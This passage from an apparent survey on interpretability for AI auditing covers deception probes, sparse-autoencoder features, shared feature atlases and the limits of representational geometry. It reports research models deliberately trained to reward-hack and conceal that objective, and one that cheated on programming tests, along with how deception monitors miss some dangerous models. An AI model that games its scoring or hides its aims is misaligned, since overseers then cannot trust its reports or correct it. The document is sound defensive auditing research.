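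Part of that drop comes from the threshold. For one probe, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 while AUROC fell only to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Cooney and colleagues had set that probe's threshold on unrelated negatives, which were answers to general instructions. They also found a calibration error in the earlier *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

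### SAE features or ordinary probes

An auditor who has recovered a hierarchy with an SAE may still get better results from ordinary probes than from probes built on the SAE's features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often generalised worse than ordinary probes when the inputs changed.

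One of their follow-up experiments is close to what a hierarchy would do. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for scientific equipment. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024. The probe for another task about politicians seemed to need all eight features.

Other comparisons are mixed. Moustafa and colleagues found SAE features and ordinary activations about equally good for detecting lies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), the best features for predicting whether a question is answerable were about 0.8 accurate, compared with 0.9 for ordinary probes, and results varied on new kinds of data. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, a classifier restricted to features linked to refusal detected disguised harmful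 requests better than a probe on the full activations, which had overfitted to undisguised ones.

The auditor can combine the two methods by using SAE features to find candidate siblings and children, then training an ordinary probe on examples of them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Better probes are useful only if they help an auditor find a problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it. This test is hard to repeat with the same teams because they know the answer afterwards.

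In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

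SAE features helped in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Features about governance led the investigator to ask about policy, and its successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A hierarchy might have led it to narrower questions, but none of the 13 tool configurations included one.

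No published study appears to have tested whether negatives chosen from a hierarchy improve an audit. A fair test would train three probes for each planted behaviour, one with unrelated negatives, one with siblings and one with negatives that are merely similar. All three would have the same positives and the same number of negatives. Investigators would then use each probe on the same models, with thresholds set to give equal numbers of false alarms on realistic traffic. For now, the case for sibling negatives rests on arithmetic and on the failures of probes trained without them.

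### How a hierarchy can mislead the auditor

A mistake in the taxonomy can pass into both the probe and its test. Suppose the taxonomy places chlorine under "industrial chemistry", a sibling of "weapons chemistry". Every training example about chlorine is then labelled negative, and the probe learns to ignore chlorine even in requests about using it as a weapon. If 20 of the 100 true targets concern chlorine, the auditor counts only the other 80. If the probe catches 76 of those and misses all 20 about chlorine, the auditor measures 95% recall when the true recall is 76%. To find the error, the auditor needs test cases labelled without the taxonomy, or a recovered hierarchy that places chlorine differently, because more cases labelled from the same taxonomy would repeat the mistake.

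A probe can also pass the first three tests on a concept that the model does not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in interpreting the presence of information in a network. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together. How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe for an unused concept can fulfil the weak hope as long as the concept correlates with the behaviour, but the strong hope requires much more, including a successful intervention.

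It is unclear what a taxonomy of deception should look like. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, a dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues want a detector for the last kind, but it is hard to tell from a transcript which kind a model is showing. They are also unsure whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. An auditor has to decide, because the answer determines whether role-play counts as a positive or a hard negative. The generic probe of Natarajan and colleagues often flagged harmless fiction, which is an error only if the auditor's taxonomy doesn't treat fiction as a kind of deception.

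Even a good deception probe may miss a dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that knowingly hides a harmful aim with one that believes the aim is right. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time, below the 33% rate for the unmodified model. Because the second model is dangerous without being deceptive, an auditor could not find it by choosing different siblings or children under "deception".

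## Building a concept library that can be reused across models

An auditor who has chosen siblings for "weapons chemistry", then trained and tested a probe on one model, should be able to reuse much of that work on the next. The definition and the test questions do not depend on the model, but the vector and the concept's place in the recovered hierarchy do. A library entry has to store these two kinds of information separately.

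### What an entry holds

| Field | Content for "weapons chemistry" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Making or using chemicals to injure people, including ordinary ones such as chlorine |
| Position | Below "chemistry" and above "nerve agents" in the human taxonomy; separately, its place in each model's own hierarchy |
| Examples and counterexamples | Weapons requests in several wordings and languages; questions about medicines and pesticides |
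| Vector or feature | For each model, the exact version, the layer, any whitening, and the vector or the SAE and feature number |
| Test results | How often targets, siblings and held-out children set off the probe, with the threshold; the effect of an intervention |
| Date | When someone last ran the tests, and on which version of the model |

A feature number identifies a feature only within a particular sparse autoencoder (SAE), so *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) specifies each feature by model, SAE and number. Retraining the SAE changes the numbering and many of the features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random seeds at one sparsity setting, 56% at a less sparse one and almost none at the least sparse. Statistics from a single run predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.869, so an auditor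 can screen candidates without training many SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from stable features. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. But two features can point in similar directions and still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the output.

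### One dictionary for a panel of models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose a library that several models share from the start. They train one sparse dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of k models. Let hᵢ(x) be model i's activation at a position x in some text. A single encoder E reads the activations of all the panel models together, and each model has its own decoder Dᵢ:

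z(x) = E(h₁(x), …, hₖ(x)),  ĥᵢ(x) = Dᵢ z(x).

Only a few entries of z are non-zero at any position. Training minimises the sum, over the panel, of the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU(h, ĥ) = |h − ĥ|² / |h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Once the atlas is trained, a language model describes each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. This happens only once.

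To attach a new model with activation t(x), Wu and Che freeze the atlas and fit only a linear decoder T that minimises FVU(t, Tz). They then train a second, smaller dictionary on whatever the atlas did not reconstruct,

r(x) = t(x) − T z(x).

This gives the auditor two channels to read. The atlas channel shows how strongly the new model's decoder uses each feature that already has a description. If d(m, j) is the column for feature j in model m's decoder, the support for that feature is

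s(m, j) = log( |d(m, j)| / median length of m's columns ).

The residual channel is the second dictionary, whose features have no descriptions yet.

Before concluding from low support that a model barely represents a feature, an auditor should check the model's support for unrelated features. In one of Wu and Che's atlases, Qwen has the lowest support of the five models for a feature about phishing and other harmful requests, at 0.13. It also has the lowest support for a feature about robots, at 0.14, so the low figure for harmful requests probably reflects something about Qwen's decoder as a whole.

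A more basic limitation is that z comes from the panel's activations, not the new model's, so the auditor has to run the whole panel on every text. Also, strong support shows only that the new model's activations change when the panel's feature is active, which can happen even if the new model lacks the concept.

The garden example makes this concrete. Suppose the panel has a "tree" feature, with a value of 1 for apple, cherry and palm trees and 0 for strawberries, wheat and lettuce. The new model has no such concept, only a number that is 1 for the rose family (apple, cherry and strawberry) and 0 for the rest. The best linear fit is

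rose family ≈ 1/3 + 1/3 · tree.

The decoder therefore has a non-zero entry for "tree", although the fit leaves 8/9 of the variance unexplained. The mismatch appears in the residual, which is largest for the strawberry (+2/3) and the palm (−2/3), the two plants that the faulty tree probe got wrong. An auditor who read only the atlas channel would miss both errors.

### How well new models attach

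Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases of 65,536 features, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, then attached the missing model to each. They also measured how much worse a model predicts the next token when the atlas's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

| Model | FVU in the panel | FVU held out | Added prediction loss in the panel | Added prediction loss held out |
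|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Wu and Che take Qwen's result as a sign that much of the model lies outside the panel. The clearer sign is the prediction loss, which rose far more for Qwen than for Mistral when each was held out. Unexplained variance rose by similar amounts, 0.20 for Qwen and 0.24 for Mistral.

The residual also contains more than what is unique to the new model. The atlas leaves 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models it was trained on, so some residual features may be concepts that the panel shares but the atlas failed to learn. Training a residual dictionary for a panel member and examining its features would be a useful control.

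### Planted objectives and political framing

To test the residual channel on a known answer, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained the residual dictionary on the models' answers to prompts that brought out each objective and to harmless control prompts. Then they ranked its features by how much more active they were on the objective prompts than on the controls. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs, across two models and three random seeds.

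They compared this with two alternatives, on Mistral only. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average for an ordinary SAE and 9th for a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models.

This is a promising result, but the comparison may favour the atlas. Its residual dictionary was trained on a few hundred transcripts chosen to display the objective, while each alternative was trained on 400 million tokens, most of them presumably unrelated to the objective. Training an SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas would show how much the atlas contributes. The alternatives' top features also separated the two kinds of transcript slightly better, with median activation ratios of 9.7 and 10.7, compared with 8.5 for the atlas. And the ranking requires prompts that already elicit the objective, which an auditor may not have.

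Suppressing the top residual features cut the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. The rate on control prompts was 0% both before and after, so this does not rule out side effects. Wu and Che note that such interventions can make answers generic, and a generic answer would also count as a success.

They also examined Qwen without planting anything. Its residual contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. Suppressing the cluster reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and reduced law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather did not change.

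Nobody knows the right answer in this case, and an automated rubric did the scoring. None of the controls were political, so the direction could affect political answers in general. Mistral's residual also had features about denying protest permits to protect public order, which makes the theme less distinctive of Qwen. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to the panel and say the cluster might disappear from the residual if the panel included models trained more like Qwen.

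### Reading the new model's own activations

Other shared libraries avoid running a panel at audit time. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels the features of one SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and fits a rotation that links them to another model's activations. When single features translated this way were used to rank texts, average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for chance. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains an encoder and a decoder for each model, all sharing one set of concepts.

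In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) learn a shared space from four models and then freeze it. They add a new model by fitting maps from it into that space and back out. When they added OLMo 2, probes trained on the other four models had an average AUROC of 0.959 on it. On the same text, about 60% of the features active in either OLMo 2 or another model were active in both.

This design has two drawbacks for detecting mismatch. Before training, Kim and colleagues screened out models whose activations did not line up with a reference model, and these are the models an overseer would most want to examine. The fit also pulls the new model's representation of each text towards the average of the first four models' representations, so some of the agreement comes from the training objective.

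A library might also store differences between models separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides a dictionary in advance into features specific to model A, features specific to model B, and shared features. Wu and Che did not compare their residual channel with this design.

### Normal for the panel, unfamiliar to people

All these methods compare models with other models, while an overseer looking for ontology mismatch wants to compare a model with people. If the new model has some concept, the atlas treats it in one of four ways:

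| | Overseers have the concept | Overseers lack the concept |
|---|---|---|
| The panel has it | Atlas feature, correctly treated as familiar | Atlas feature that looks normal |
| The panel lacks it | Residual feature, possibly a false alarm | Residual feature, correctly flagged |

The top right cell is the dangerous one. Suppose that every panel model and the new model sort plants by descent. The atlas has a "rose family" feature, the new model supports it strongly, and the residual contains nothing about plants. The auditor would correctly report that the new model is typical, even though all of the models might answer a question about trees wrongly. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything the whole panel shares will look normal. This is a realistic worry because models learn from overlapping text and, as with the survey taxonomies, can agree with one another more than people do.

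An overseer still has to compare the atlas with a human taxonomy, but with a shared library they only need to do this once per atlas. If the comparison turns up a feature with no human counterpart, the overseer can check every attached model's support for that feature.

### Names that a machine wrote

The comparison with a human taxonomy could fail at the naming stage. A language model might label the "rose family" feature "fruit trees" if apples and cherries appear in the strongest examples. Wu and Che treat their feature names as hypotheses that need testing on new examples and by intervention.

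Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used translations to test such labels. The features came from Gemma-3-27B, responded to the same content in English and Russian, and had labels that described a topic or meaning. At the deepest layer tested, they missed 7% of English rewordings and 30% of Serbian versions. Serbian has two alphabets that convert exactly into each other, yet the features missed 35% of sentences in Cyrillic and 26% in Latin script.

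Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label fit the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the other cases, the feature had activated on the English and Russian versions because of something the label left out. Library entries therefore need examples in several languages, and counterexamples that activate the feature but don't belong to the concept. If no existing word fits a feature, a new name may be less misleading.

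### Browsing from general to specific

An auditor also needs a way to find entries among tens of thousands of features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a tool called Concept Explorer for this and tried it on 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2. It works as follows:

1. GPT5-mini writes a short description of each feature from the 16 contexts that activate it most strongly.
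2. A text-embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. The tool links features with similar vectors and takes random walks along the links. The features it visits most often become landmarks and form the next level up. Repeating this step gives further levels.
4. Each level becomes a two-dimensional map. Selecting a landmark opens the region around it on the level below.

One landmark for symbols and markers had 20 features in its region. Opening it revealed separate groups for programming tokens, placeholders and list separators.

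The resulting hierarchy reflects the descriptions more than SmolLM2 itself. Two features are neighbours if GPT5-mini described them in similar words, even if they are never active together. This can go wrong when descriptions pick up artefacts of the prompt to GPT5-mini, which marked each activating token with double angle brackets. Several descriptions mention those brackets as if they were part of the original text, and one group on the map includes placeholder markers of this form.

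The levels do not express "is a kind of" links either. A landmark is a feature with many similar neighbours, but it isn't necessarily more general than they are. Likewise, a feature that Marcílio-Jr and Eler would call rare has an unusual description, but it may often be active.

An auditor could check how much of the map reflects the model by building a second hierarchy from co-activation and correlating the distances between features in the map with those in the second hierarchy. If the correlation is no higher than after shuffling the descriptions, the map reflects only the text of the descriptions. Auditors could still use it to look for candidate siblings, as long as nobody copies its links into the "position" field.

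### Upkeep when models change

Concept vectors can remain usable after a model is updated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A large rotation is therefore not enough reason to discard a library entry. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and an auditor who reuses a probe should expect such faults to carry over.

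Vectors can transfer between model sizes too. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. SAEs seem harder to transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes and steering vectors with a linear map, but its SAEs needed further training.

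Further training of an SAE may not restore an entry, however. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two models for five generations on text the previous generation had written, and compared each generation with a version trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAEs became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations, especially in Gemma's later layers. Fine-tuning the SAEs reversed most of this decline. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the best single features still predicted concepts less well than in the comparison version, although all the features together predicted them about as well.

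Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a concept lies entirely along one feature, and retraining rotates that feature and another by 45 degrees in their shared plane. Together, the two features still reconstruct the same activations, but each now carries only 0.71 of the concept. A library entry that lists one feature number would be out of date even though the reconstruction error had not changed. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because Gemma's features largely recovered on the same test and training only on a model's own text is harsher than most updates.

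A model can also keep a concept but use it differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about who wrote a text. Probes on the text transferred between the base and final versions of a model with little loss, but the two versions used the information differently after the text. An auditor who only reran the old probe would have missed this change, so auditors also need to repeat the intervention after each update.

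After an update, the auditor can start with the easiest check, which is to score the stored examples with the old vector. If the scores do not drop, the auditor still needs to check the threshold on harmless requests. If they do, the next step is to refit the vector and test whether the concept still has the same parent and siblings. The auditor also needs to save copies of the labels, because Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, can change its labels without a version number or date, as Karne points out. Feature numbers do not carry over from one shared atlas to another, so replacing an outdated panel means interpreting the features again.

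## Whether geometry is too coarse for oversight

Even if a library entry passes every check so far, an overseer may have learned little about how the model will behave. Passing means that the entry's vector works on held-out words, that the result is neither trivial nor a by-product of word co-occurrence, and that the concept has the same parent and siblings in the model as in the human taxonomy. But similar behaviour can come from very different geometry, a probe can give the right answers for the wrong reason, and many things that matter for safety are not categories.

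### One function, many geometries

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but we can choose Q to stretch and skew the hidden representation in almost any way. The same freedom makes the raw angles between a language model's unembedding vectors arbitrary.

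A hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores. Take a network that sees a dog, a dolphin or a trout, each as a separate input, and should output 1 for a mammal and −1 for a fish. Here are two versions with two hidden units each:

| | Hidden units in network A | Hidden units in network B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Dolphin | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 |
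| Trout | (−1, 0) | (−1, 3) | −1 |

Both networks compute their output from the first unit and give the second a weight of 0. In network B, the second unit records whether the animal lives in water. The dolphin has a cosine of 1 with the dog and −1 with the trout in network A, but 0.32 and 0.80 in network B. Network B classifies every animal correctly, and habitat doesn't affect its output, but an overseer who compared these hidden layers with a taxonomy would conclude that it classifies the dolphin as a fish.

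Conversely, two networks can have identical geometry but compute different functions. If we keep B's hidden layer but read the output from the second unit, with a weight of 1/3, the output now indicates whether an animal lives in water.

Braun and colleagues show the extent of this freedom in a network that learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, while the outputs still gave the hierarchy correctly. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

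*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, under the stricter condition that the output must stay the same for every possible input. The changes it covers all amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Network B's habitat unit is an added feature.

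XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, illustrates the result. Wide networks that computed exactly the same function had almost uncorrelated hidden geometries, while networks that computed different functions had highly correlated ones.

The range of possible geometries grows with the number of hidden units. Suppose an overseer measures the similarity between each pair of P test items in the hidden layer and correlates these values with a reference. If the inputs are sufficiently independent of one another and the network uses a common type of activation function such as ReLU, then

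P(P − 1)/2 − 1

spare hidden units are enough to bring the correlation as close as we like to 1 or to −1, whatever function the network computes. For the eight animals used earlier to compare scores, that is 27 spare units. A good match could therefore belong to a network that does something quite different, and a terrible match to one that answers every question correctly.

### What training does to this freedom

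These results show which networks are possible, but training may rarely produce them. An elephant, for example, would probably not appear in a network unless someone put it there. Braun and colleagues therefore ask what would make a network more likely to develop a geometry that reflects its task.

Robustness to noise in the inputs does not, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for networks A and B. Good performance on new data doesn't either. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to

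|H|² + |W₂|²,

where H contains the hidden activations for all the inputs and |·|² is the sum of squared entries. This sum is 4 for network A and 22 for network B. The reason is easy to see in B. If noise changes the habitat unit's output weight from 0 to 0.1, the outputs for the dolphin and the trout both shift by 0.3, whereas in A the second unit is always 0 and the same change does nothing.

For a given task, all the solutions that minimise the sum in these linear networks have the same pairwise similarities. In the hierarchy experiment, items that were close in the hierarchy also had similar hidden representations. Theiss and colleagues reach a comparable result for nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights removes the idle features and scales each remaining feature by its contribution to the output.

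This is a good reason to expect more order in trained networks than the elephants suggest, since common training methods tend to favour small weights. But it only removes information that no part of the training task needs. A language model has to predict sentences about where dolphins live as well as what they are, so information about habitat helps it even if habitat doesn't affect the answer to the overseer's question. The activation for "dolphin" may contain both kinds of information, and their relative strength need not reflect how much each influences that answer.

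Theiss and colleagues also question the more general hope that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so force capable models towards the same representations. If models grow along with their tasks, the number of possible implementations need not fall.

Removing the habitat unit from network B changes no outputs, which shows that the apparent mismatch has no effect on this task. Geometry alone can't show this. A network's hidden representations can also change without changing its function, and this can break a probe. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift while its function stayed fixed, a linear decoder fitted to the original hidden layer soon stopped working.

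### Labels that come out true

The next argument concerns the step from geometry to meaning. Suppose a developer could guarantee an honest reporter for the AI that guards the diamond. This reporter looks up each word of a question in the predictor's internals and reports what it finds. The developer trains it on questions with known answers. Training searches for a dictionary, a way to assign words to parts of the predictor, under which the known answers are true. Many dictionaries may meet this condition, but only one of them assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds.

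Logicians call a sentence true in a model if it holds under some assignment of its words to objects. Truth in this sense is easy to achieve, because we can choose the assignment to suit the sentences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument to question whether the truth of our sentences could determine what our words refer to.

A linear probe, which is a weighted sum with a threshold, can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points in a space of d dimensions, provided the points are in general position. Gemma 2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so a probe can fit 2,049 labelled examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out examples would reveal that a probe had fitted random labels, but not that it had learned "the camera shows a diamond" instead of "there is a diamond", if the camera works in all the examples.

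A hierarchy makes a false dictionary harder to find, because the dictionary has to preserve the links between concepts as well as the answers, but more than one dictionary can still fit. In the seven-word tree that runs from "organism" down to "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", we can swap the two branches at any of the three forks without breaking a link, which gives 2³ = 8 ways to attach the labels. A 15-word tree of the same form has 128. Real taxonomies are less regular, so they allow fewer of these swaps, but one small part of a taxonomy often looks much like another.

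In practice, the recovered hierarchies avoid this problem by starting from words. The vector for "fish" comes from words like "trout" and "shark", so nobody could confuse it with the vector for "bird". But a model that predicts human text must represent how people use the word "fish", whatever other concepts it has. A hierarchy built from words may therefore describe the model's representation of human usage, which a human simulator would also rely on. It is much weaker evidence about the concepts the model uses to predict what will happen in the vault.

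The overseer can address this problem with evidence about the model's workings that the labels do not supply: which inputs activate the supposed "diamond" variable, which later computations use it, and when it first appeared in training. A variable that appeared when the model learned to recognise gems, and that later steps use to predict how an object scratches glass, is a better candidate than one that only matches the answers.

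### What an "is a kind of" tree leaves out

Even with the right dictionary, a tree of categories doesn't show what causes what. Two predictors could have identical trees, with "diamond" under "gem", "camera" under "device", and every other link matching WordNet. One could represent the camera's image as depending on the diamond, while the other represents it as depending on whatever is in front of the lens, which could be a photograph. This difference determines whether the overseer can trust an answer based on the image.

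*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that illustrates the problem well, though the paper uses it for a different purpose. A clinic sends patients with chest pain for rapid review if they score at least 2. An abnormal ECG and a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, add 1 point each, and being over 65 adds half a point. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1 point. A 70-year-old with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the clinic sends the patient for rapid review. A hierarchy could correctly record that troponin is a protein without showing that the troponin result changed the decision.

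Pafla and colleagues also argue that what a thing is depends on what people do with it. Wood and metal arranged in a certain way count as a hammer because people drive nails with them. If someone uses a hammer to break a window, it is still a kind of tool in the taxonomy, but its role has changed. A tree with one parent for each concept cannot represent that change, even though the change may be the only thing that matters in an audit.

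Pafla and colleagues' stronger claim is that explainers bring their own abstractions and then mistake them for the model's. This claim applies directly to methods that start from a human taxonomy, and less to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), at least until someone names the features. Pafla and colleagues accept that such simplified pictures of a model can be useful for analysis and debugging, which are closer to an auditor's work than to the clinic staff's.

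A concept hierarchy also leaves out a model's values, because it doesn't rank outcomes as preferences do. Two models might both classify white lies and forgery as kinds of deception, while one avoids both and the other avoids only the deception an overseer is likely to notice.

Some of a model's concepts may also be hard to find by searching for nouns. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a study in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to a well-known neuron in an image classifier. The neuron seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cats and cars, but Cammarata realised that it was detecting a V shape. The same network contains more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Someone looking for "cat" under "animal" and "car" under "vehicle" would have mistaken the V-shape neuron for a mixture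 of cat and car.

One neuron in a language model tracks the satisfaction of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and Cammarata reports that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of neurons) have one main function. If that estimate is right, much of a model's ontology may be understandable but have no place in WordNet.

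These gaps are a limit of the tree rather than of geometry in general. Linear Hierarchical Encoding already recovers some other kinds of links, such as the one between Osaka and Japan. An overseer could add relations for parts, uses and typical causes, but each would need its own reference and controls. For causes, measuring where vectors lie will not be enough, because the overseer needs to know how a change in one thing affects another.

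### Days on a circle

Geometry can also be richer than a set of directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle in their activations and the months of the year in another. They found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar vectors. The models also use these circles, because changing an activation's position on the circle changed the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

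In a taxonomy, the seven days are siblings under "day of the week". The ideal siblings of Park and colleagues' theory form a simplex, in which every pair can be equally far apart. On a circle, each day has two close neighbours. With vectors measured from the centre, the cosines are:

| Monday compared with | Circle | Regular simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday or Sunday | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | −0.22 | −0.17 |
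| Thursday or Friday | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| Average | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The averages agree because the seven day vectors sum to zero in both arrangements. A score that averages over all pairs of siblings therefore can't detect the circle. It also can't distinguish a circle in calendar order from one in alphabetical order. A model that arranged the days alphabetically would have the correct tree but do badly at questions about the calendar.

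Curvature also affects interventions. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies in the direction of Tuesday, at 0.62 times the usual length. An auditor who replaced half of "Monday" with half of "Wednesday" might expect the model to be undecided between the two, but the model might answer "Tuesday" instead.

This limit is real but manageable. A linear probe can still pick out each day, since a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others, and the parent concept is unaffected. The overseer mainly has to look at siblings together, in whatever plane or larger subspace they occupy, before assuming that each has its own direction. Other shapes may be harder to recognise than a circle, though, particularly for concepts without a familiar order.

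### What similarity can guarantee

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) offer a more positive result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They call two representations similar if neither adds information about the input once we know the other. Similar representations can support the same answers to any question that the input settles. But two representations can contain the same information about one question and differ on everything else, so a match on one question doesn't show that they are similar.

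This is consistent with Braun and colleagues, because similarity in Almudévar and Ortega's sense guarantees only what a system could output. If two networks share a hidden layer, either could produce mammals or habitats as its output, depending on its output weights.

It also depends on who is reading. Almudévar and Ortega measure usable information, which is the amount by which a representation Z improves the predictions of Y that a given family of predictors can make:

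I(Z → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Each H here is the lowest average prediction loss that the family can achieve, first without Z and then with it. Suppose Z consists of two random bits and Y is their XOR. An unrestricted predictor gets one bit of usable information from Z, while a linear one gets none. Two models can therefore differ under a linear comparison even when a more flexible predictor could get the same information from both. The choice of measure also mattered in the concept frustration experiments, where ordinary Euclidean similarity did not detect a difference that a task-weighted measure did.

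Their most useful result for concept hierarchies is that if two representations are equivalent for a detailed question, they are also equivalent for every coarser question whose answer follows from it. Agreement on whether something is a trout, a shark or a dolphin guarantees agreement on whether it is a fish, but not on whether it is dangerous, because that does not follow from its place in the taxonomy. A match with WordNet therefore guarantees agreement only on questions that WordNet can answer, and only if the match in information is exact, which no score in the earlier comparisons comes close to establishing.

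Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to get from geometry to the algorithm that a model uses. Their test deals with the freedom in the hidden layer by comparing sets of networks instead of single ones:

1. Find the parts of each model that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change or remove some of those parts, which gives variants that presumably still use the same algorithm.
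3. Check whether the first model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second model. Do the same with the roles reversed.
4. Repeat with many variants. If each model is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0. If the two are impossible to tell apart, it is 1.

The first test used a task with known algorithms, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. It compared six solutions written by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. The sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting solutions, so the score also detected similarity among different sorting solutions. On a task where a language model must work out who received a drink from whom, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within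 the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits.

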